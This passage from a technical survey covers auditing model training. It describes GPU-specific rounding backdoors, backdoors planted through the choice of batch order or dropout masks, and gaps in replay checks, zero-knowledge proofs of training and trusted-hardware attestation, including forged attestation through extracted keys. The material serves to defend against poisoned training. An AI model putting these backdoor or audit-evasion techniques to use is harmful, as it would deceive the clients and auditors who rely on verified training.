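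The attack first adjusts the weights until the model gives two labels almost equal scores for the chosen picture, while keeping its other answers the same. It then tries many small changes to the weights until rounding makes the two machines produce different labels. Some changes flip five bits in the weights, and others reorder the weights so that the network computes the same function in exact arithmetic but adds the numbers in a different order.

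Möller and colleagues tested three models on five NVIDIA GPU setups, with 100 randomly chosen pictures for each pair of setups. In 32-bit arithmetic, the success rate was about 94% or higher for every pair except an A100 and a virtual partition of an A100, which gave identical results for one of the models. The altered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original accuracy. The attack could also target one GPU type while leaving the model correct on all the others, with success rates of 64% to 99%.

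The attack is narrow. It changes the model's answer only for pictures the attacker picked in advance, and it stopped working when there were more than four. It is also easy to disrupt, since one more training step on clean data left about 6% of the backdoors working in one model and less than 1% in the other two. Changing the batch size did not reliably disable the backdoors, and switching to mixed precision still left 10% to 25% of them working.

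This is another reason for the photo company to test the model on the hardware it will use. If the company adds a training step to remove such backdoors, it should run that step itself or include it in the audit, because the new weights won't match the verified ones.

Nobody seems to have tested whether these edits would pass an approximate replay. Reordered weights should be easy to spot in a position-by-position comparison of weights or gradients, but RTTD might miss them because the model's behaviour stays nearly the same. Five flipped bits could be much harder to find. In an exact replay, either edit would change the hash.

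### Manipulated dropout and data order

Whether a method can catch manipulated randomness depends on which random choices it fixes in advance and which it accepts as honest variation.

| Method | Data order | Dropout masks |
|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-Learning | The trainer's own log | Assumed fixed |
| Proof-of-Training-Data | Fixed in advance | Visible only through what the model memorised |
| RTTD | Honest variation | Honest variation in the tests' design |
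| OVIG | Fixed in advance | Fixed by the declared seed |

In Proof-of-Learning, the auditor retrains on the batches in the trainer's log, so the replay matches even if the trainer chose those batches to plant a backdoor, as in the attack of Shumailov and colleagues. A manipulated dropout mask also passes if the trainer supplies the mask. If the auditor regenerates the mask from the seed instead, the check fails when the resulting difference exceeds the tolerance.

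The check on starting weights has a similar gap. Jia and colleagues test whether each layer's weights follow the declared distribution, which usually exposes a model that has already trained for a few steps. But rearranged starting weights have the same distribution and would pass.

Proof-of-Training-Data requires the trainer to commit to the data order beforehand, which Choi and colleagues say rules out known ways of forging a record. Its memorisation test would probably detect examples that the trainer moved to a distant part of the run, but not examples reordered within one segment. It might also detect sample dropping, which keeps the model from learning one class, but the signal could be weak. Suppose 2% of learned photographs fall below the 10% cutoff. If a tenth of the photographs are violent images that the model never learned from, the overall share below the cutoff rises only to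 2.8%. The auditor should therefore calculate this share separately for each category.

RTTD gave each server its own seed, so differences in data order and augmentation were part of the honest cluster. Jia and colleagues argue in a footnote that a maliciously ordered batch would still stand out from randomly drawn ones, but their main experiments don't test this. A dropout attack that changes behaviour only slightly could also fall within the cluster. The client can leave less room for such attacks by giving every provider the same seed.

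OVIG has the best chance of detecting the manipulation, because its auditors replay each interval with the declared order and seed. Su and colleagues did not test manipulated dropout or data order, but they easily detected a trainer that left out a tenth of each batch. Dropping every unit for the violent images, which make up a tenth of the company's photographs, should have a comparable effect on the gradient. A single manipulated batch early in a 2,000-step interval might be much harder to detect at the end of the interval.

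The seed fully determines the data order and dropout masks, so the auditor doesn't need a tolerance for them. If the replay regenerates them from the seed instead of taking them from the trainer's log, the tolerance has to cover only rounding differences.

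## Proving correct execution with cryptography or trusted hardware

An auditor who replays a run has to repeat much of the training and see the data and weights, which a provider may want to keep secret. With a cryptographic proof or trusted hardware, the trainer can supply evidence that someone else can check with little computation and without seeing the data or weights.

### What a proof of training contains

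A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. In a proof of training, the statement is that a certain model came from running a declared algorithm on a certain dataset. *ZKBoost* (2026) applies the idea to a method based on decision trees. It requires that a trainer without a dataset and a model that fit the statement have only a negligible chance of producing a valid proof, and that the proof reveal nothing about the data or the model beyond the commitments to them.

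The trainer commits to the data and the starting weights, then writes each training step as a set of equations. For a layer with inputs $A$, weights $W$, outputs $Z$ and output gradients $G_Z$, plain gradient descent gives

$$Z = AW, \qquad G_W = A^{\top} G_Z, \qquad W' = W - \eta\, G_W$$

Proof systems handle these equations well because they contain only additions and multiplications. ReLU is harder because it compares a number with zero. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *zkDL*, have the trainer commit to the binary digits of every number that enters a ReLU unit. The equation $b(b-1)=0$ forces each digit $b$ to be 0 or 1. If the sign digit $b_s$ is 1 for negative numbers, the unit's output is

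$$a = (1 - b_s)\, z$$

The same digit determines which gradients the unit blocks on the way back.

### Checking a product without computing it

Most of the work in training is matrix multiplication, and checking a product takes far less work than computing it. The simplest method is a test by the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds. Suppose the trainer claims that

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 6 \\ 7 & 8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 19 & 22 \\ 43 & 51 \end{pmatrix}$$

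The last entry should be 50. The auditor picks a random vector, say $(2, 3)$. Multiplying it by the second matrix gives $(28, 38)$, and multiplying that result by the first matrix gives $(104, 236)$. Multiplying the claimed product by the same vector gives $(104, 239)$, so the claim is false.

Multiplying two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices by the usual method takes about 1.1 billion multiplications, while the test takes 3.1 million. Proof systems work with whole numbers modulo a large prime $p$. If the auditor picks each entry of the vector at random from all $p$ values, a false product passes with probability at most $1/p$.

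The trainer must commit to the product before learning the vector. A trainer who knew the vector was $(2, 3)$ could change the bottom row from $(43, 50)$ to $(46, 48)$, which also gives 236.

Freivalds' test requires the auditor to see the matrices, but the sum-check protocol, which zkDL uses, does not. The protocol treats each matrix as a polynomial and reduces the claim about the product to a claim about one sum, here with 1,024 terms. In each round, the trainer sends a short polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 should be the sums of the two halves of the terms. The auditor checks that these two values add up to the claimed total and replies with a random number, which turns the claim into one about a sum with half as many terms. After ten rounds, the auditor needs only one value from each matrix's polynomial, and the trainer can prove those values against the commitments without revealing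 the matrices.

The trainer can also derive the random numbers by hashing its own earlier messages. The result is a file that anyone can check later.

### Training with whole numbers

Because these proofs use whole numbers, the trainer has to replace floating-point arithmetic with fixed-point arithmetic, in which every number is a multiple of a fixed unit. In zkDL the unit is $2^{-16}$, or about 0.000015, and values range from −32,768 to just under 32,768. Multiplying two such numbers gives a result in units of $2^{-32}$, so the program divides by $2^{16}$ and rounds. The proof also covers the remainder, because otherwise a dishonest trainer could round however it liked.

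Whole numbers give the same sum in any order, so every machine should get the same weights. But the resulting model differs from the one PyTorch would have produced. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a gradient of 0.005, the update is 0.000005, which is a third of a unit and rounds to zero. The weight would not change until its gradient grew, whereas 32-bit floating-point training would normally accumulate such small updates.

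Functions such as exponentials need approximations or lookup tables, and Riasi, Wang and colleagues (2025) note that converting a floating-point model to fixed-point makes these functions less precise. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, report that perplexity rose by 2–3% in their fixed-point version of fine-tuning. This increase may be acceptable, but the client should test the fixed-point model itself and deploy exactly those weights. Chen and colleagues hid a backdoor in the rounding differences between a model and its compiled version, so a proof about one version is weak evidence about another.

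### Proofs that allow rounding

The obvious alternative is a proof system that tolerates small errors. Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, give one for calculations made of additions and multiplications. If $C(x)$ is the exact result and $y$ the claimed one, the auditor

- always accepts an honest trainer if $|y - C(x)| \le \Delta_0$;
- rejects with high probability if $|y - C(x)| > \Delta$.

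Loosening the checks in an exact protocol would not work by itself. The sum-check protocol is secure because a false claim almost never satisfies an exact equation at a random point. With a tolerance, a false claim only has to come close, and a dishonest trainer can shrink its error a little in every round. Bitan and others controlled this problem for a single sum. Das and colleagues extended the result to whole calculations by picking all random points from the unit circle in the complex plane, where they can limit the errors, and by setting the tolerances in reverse order, starting with the last check.

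This work by Das and colleagues matches the way GPUs calculate more closely than any earlier cryptographic proof, but it is theoretical and probably can't certify an ordinary training run. The precision they show to be sufficient grows roughly in proportion to the number of consecutive operations, while GPUs work with a fixed 16 or 32 bits. The guarantee also concerns the exact result, without rounding, and over 50,000 steps rounding errors can grow so much that even an honest run ends far from it. A trainer could prove each step separately, but an attacker could then exploit the error allowed at every step, as with approximate replay.

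### What the proofs cost

An early system in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues, 2023) handled only logistic regression, a simple classifier. zkDL handled a network with 10 million weights that same year. Kaizen, from *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024), proves the training of VGG-11, an image classifier of about the same size. The largest models in the table and the figures for its first row come from *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026).

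| System | Model and weights | What the proof covers | Proving time | Proof size | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Logistic regression, 1,000 | Training | 10 minutes, plus 62 to commit | 350 MB | 30 s |
| zkDL | Fully connected network, 10 million | One step on 64 images, averaged over 1,024 steps | 0.86 s | 0.03 kB, plus 8.7 kB of commitments | 0.19 s |
| Kaizen | VGG-11, 10 million | The run so far, extended by one step on 16 images | 22 minutes per step | 1.36 MB in total | 0.1 s in total |
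| zkLLMPoT | Four language models, 1.1 to 1.5 billion | One evaluation on 512 tokens, no training | 41–59 s, plus 138–206 to commit | 17–20 MiB | 0.4 s |

zkDL is fast partly because its network has a simple, repetitive structure. The commitments separate the layers and steps from each other, so the trainer can stack similar operations and prove them together, in any order. Proving everything in sequence took 49 seconds per step. Kaizen instead folds each step's proof into the previous one, so the auditor's work doesn't grow with the length of the run.

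At these rates, zkDL would take about 12 hours to produce the proofs for 50,000 steps, and the auditor would take almost three hours to check them. Kaizen would take about two years to produce its proofs, and the auditor would take a tenth of a second to check them. Liang and colleagues quote a lower figure for Kaizen, about 15 minutes per step, but the proofs would still take 17 months.

A training step of zkDL's test network takes about 4 billion arithmetic operations, which an A100 GPU should finish in roughly a millisecond. Proving the step therefore takes something like a thousand times as long as performing it. For Kaizen, the ratio is probably in the hundreds of thousands. By comparison, a full replay takes about as much computation as the original run.

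zkLLMPoT, in the last row, proves an evaluation of the finished model and none of the training steps, so it doesn't show that proofs of training now work for models with a billion weights. The trainer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then picks test texts, and the trainer proves how well the committed model does on them. Proving one such evaluation still takes thousands of times longer than running it. The times are also sums of separate measurements of the main operations, made on synthetic numbers, rather than timings of one complete proof.

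The certificate is useful if a provider keeps its weights secret and might otherwise show the auditor one model and deliver another. It gives almost no protection against poisoning, because a model with a backdoor scores normally on text without the trigger. Liang and colleagues warn against reading the certificate as a broader guarantee of safety or origin.

### Whether the random draws are inside the proof

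A proof of training can be valid even if the trainer chose every random draw. Sun and colleagues list the forward pass, the loss, the gradients and the weight updates as the operations for their test network, but they list no rule for picking the batches. The protocol of *VeriLoRA* (2025), a system for fine-tuning language models, includes no proof for the step that samples a batch. A trainer could therefore use the matched batches of Shumailov and colleagues to plant a backdoor.

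How much a dishonest trainer can gain depends on how much of the randomness the proof covers:

| What the proof establishes | What the trainer can still do |
|---|---|
| The arithmetic of each step | Pick any batch order or dropout mask |
| The arithmetic, and that every draw follows from a seed the trainer picked | Try many seeds and keep a favourable one |
| The arithmetic, and that every draw follows from a seed agreed after the trainer committed to the code and data | Neither |

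In *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues measured how much the choice of seed can change a model's predictions. They trained logistic regression models with 1,000 different seeds on each of five datasets and compared their predictions with those of a reference model. On the most sensitive dataset, for 13.5% of the reference model's confident predictions on test examples, at least one seed gave the opposite result. On the least sensitive, the share was 1.5%. Any probability above 55% counted as confident, and no single seed reversed all these predictions. But a trainer who wants to change the result for one particular loan application or photograph needs to reverse only that prediction.

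Tan and colleagues avoid the problem by proving something about the finished model instead. For some types of model, the training loss has a single lowest point, $w^*$. If the loss includes a penalty on large weights with strength $\lambda$, then

$$\|w - w^*\| \le \frac{\|\nabla L(w)\|}{\lambda}$$

A small gradient therefore proves that the weights are close to the best possible ones, whatever seed the trainer used. When the distance was at most 0.01, none of the 1,000 nearby models sampled for each dataset reversed a confident prediction. The proofs took between 13 minutes and five hours to produce. The photo company can't use this method because the loss of an ordinary deep network has many low points.

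The company can use a seed agreed with the trainer, as described earlier. Tan and colleagues object that this becomes impractical with many verifiers, since each would want its own seed and its own training run, but here there is only one client. If the seed is public, the proof doesn't have to include the PRNG, because the auditor can generate the batch order and the masks and insert them into the equations as known values. The auditor would have to regenerate 20 billion draws, which is more work than checking a short proof but far less than training.

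If the seed or the choice of examples has to stay secret, the proof must include the derivation, perhaps through a verifiable random function. Akgül and colleagues offer two ways to select batches, one that anyone can replay and one that hides which examples the trainer used. They report that proving each fine-tuning step takes 17 to 31 seconds.

### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and from the machine's administrators. Intel's version, TDX, protects a whole virtual machine. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode extends the protection to the GPU by encrypting its connections to the processor and to other GPUs.

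Attestation lets the client check what software is running. The processor hashes the software loaded at launch and signs this hash, called a measurement, with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The GPU supplies a similar report. If the measurement matches the declared program, the client can release the decryption key for its photographs, knowing that only this program will receive it.

The launch measurement doesn't cover data that the program loads later. Akgül and colleagues point out that trusted hardware alone can't settle disputes over which data a run used. The declared program therefore has to hash the data, settings and seed as it reads them. After training, it has to sign these hashes and the hash of the finished weights with a key created inside the environment.

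Like a replay, attestation and cryptographic proofs don't show that the declared program is harmless. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) similarly note in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that a protected program can confirm where its input came from but not whether the input is correct.

The hardware is already available. Google Cloud offers protected virtual machines with H100 GPUs, according to *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026). In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured how much the protection slows down the newer B200. Training language models with 41 and 43 billion weights on eight GPUs took 10–13% longer, entirely because of encrypted traffic between the GPUs. Generating text took only 1–3% longer with the right settings, but up to 40% longer with the wrong ones. Asad and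 Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, tested a single machine, and assumed the hardware was secure.

Protected mode also has two reported side effects that matter for replay. It blocks a feature that some kernels use to combine results from several GPUs, so the software falls back on other kernels. It also makes GPU timers unreliable, so software that picks kernels by timing them may pick different ones. Either effect could change the order of additions, so an auditor who needs identical weights should replay the run in the same mode.

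### Attacks on the hardware

Attestation depends on the signing keys staying secret. Someone who extracts a valid key from one chip can sign a report for a training run that happened on an unprotected machine or never happened. In October 2025, academic researchers showed that this was possible with an attack called TEE.fail. Using equipment costing less than $1,000, they read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory, recovered attestation keys from Intel machines, and forged reports. They also used the keys to undermine NVIDIA's GPU protection. The attack requires physical access to the server, which rules out most outsiders but not a rogue employee or the provider, the attackers the photo company has most reason to worry about.

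The machine's owner can use side channels without a key. The owner can't read the protected memory but can observe how the program behaves and decide when it runs. The thread-scheduling attack of Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues worked this way. A protected virtual machine makes this harder because the operating system that manages the threads is inside the protected area. The host still controls when the virtual processors run, but pausing them doesn't help an attacker if training is synchronous.

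### Protecting only the random number generator

A provider that can't run the whole job in protected mode could run just the random number generator there. This small program would receive the hash of the specification, take part in the seed agreement, and sign and send the batch order and dropout masks for each step. Like the separate process suggested earlier, it would never have access to the photographs, labels or weights. The company's masks are about 51 kilobytes per step, so sending them would hardly slow training.

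The signature wouldn't show that the training program applied the masks, so the auditor would still have to replay some steps. The generator must always return the same draw for the same step, or the provider could restart it until it produced a convenient mask. If the auditor will see the seed anyway, this arrangement adds little to the plain seed protocol. It is more useful for privacy noise, because the seed can stay hidden even from the trainer. However, an attacker who broke the hardware could learn the noise and forge the signatures.

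### Choosing between them

| | Zero-knowledge proof | Trusted hardware |
|---|---|---|
| What the client must trust | Cryptographic assumptions, the checking software, the translation of the program into equations | The manufacturer, its keys, physical security at the data centre |
| What stays private | Data and weights, from the auditor | Data and weights, from the provider's staff and the auditor |
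| Largest training demonstrated in the work above | About 10 million weights | About 43 billion weights on eight GPUs |
| Extra time | About a thousand times the training time or more | 10–13% |

The privacy row matters to the photo company, which owns the photographs and would rather hide them from the provider. Only trusted hardware does this. In a zero-knowledge proof, the trainer sees everything and hides it from the auditor, which suits a provider with a secret model.

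Trusted hardware could also strengthen checks that require less computation. Liu and Sharma consider zero-knowledge proofs usually too slow for training. Running their recording program in a trusted execution environment would protect it better than obfuscating its code, at least against a trainer without physical access to the machine.

For a run of this size, the company should use trusted hardware to keep its photographs private, and still have an auditor replay the run from the beginning in an environment that the provider doesn't control. If someone has forged the attestation to hide a different run, the replay will produce different weights.
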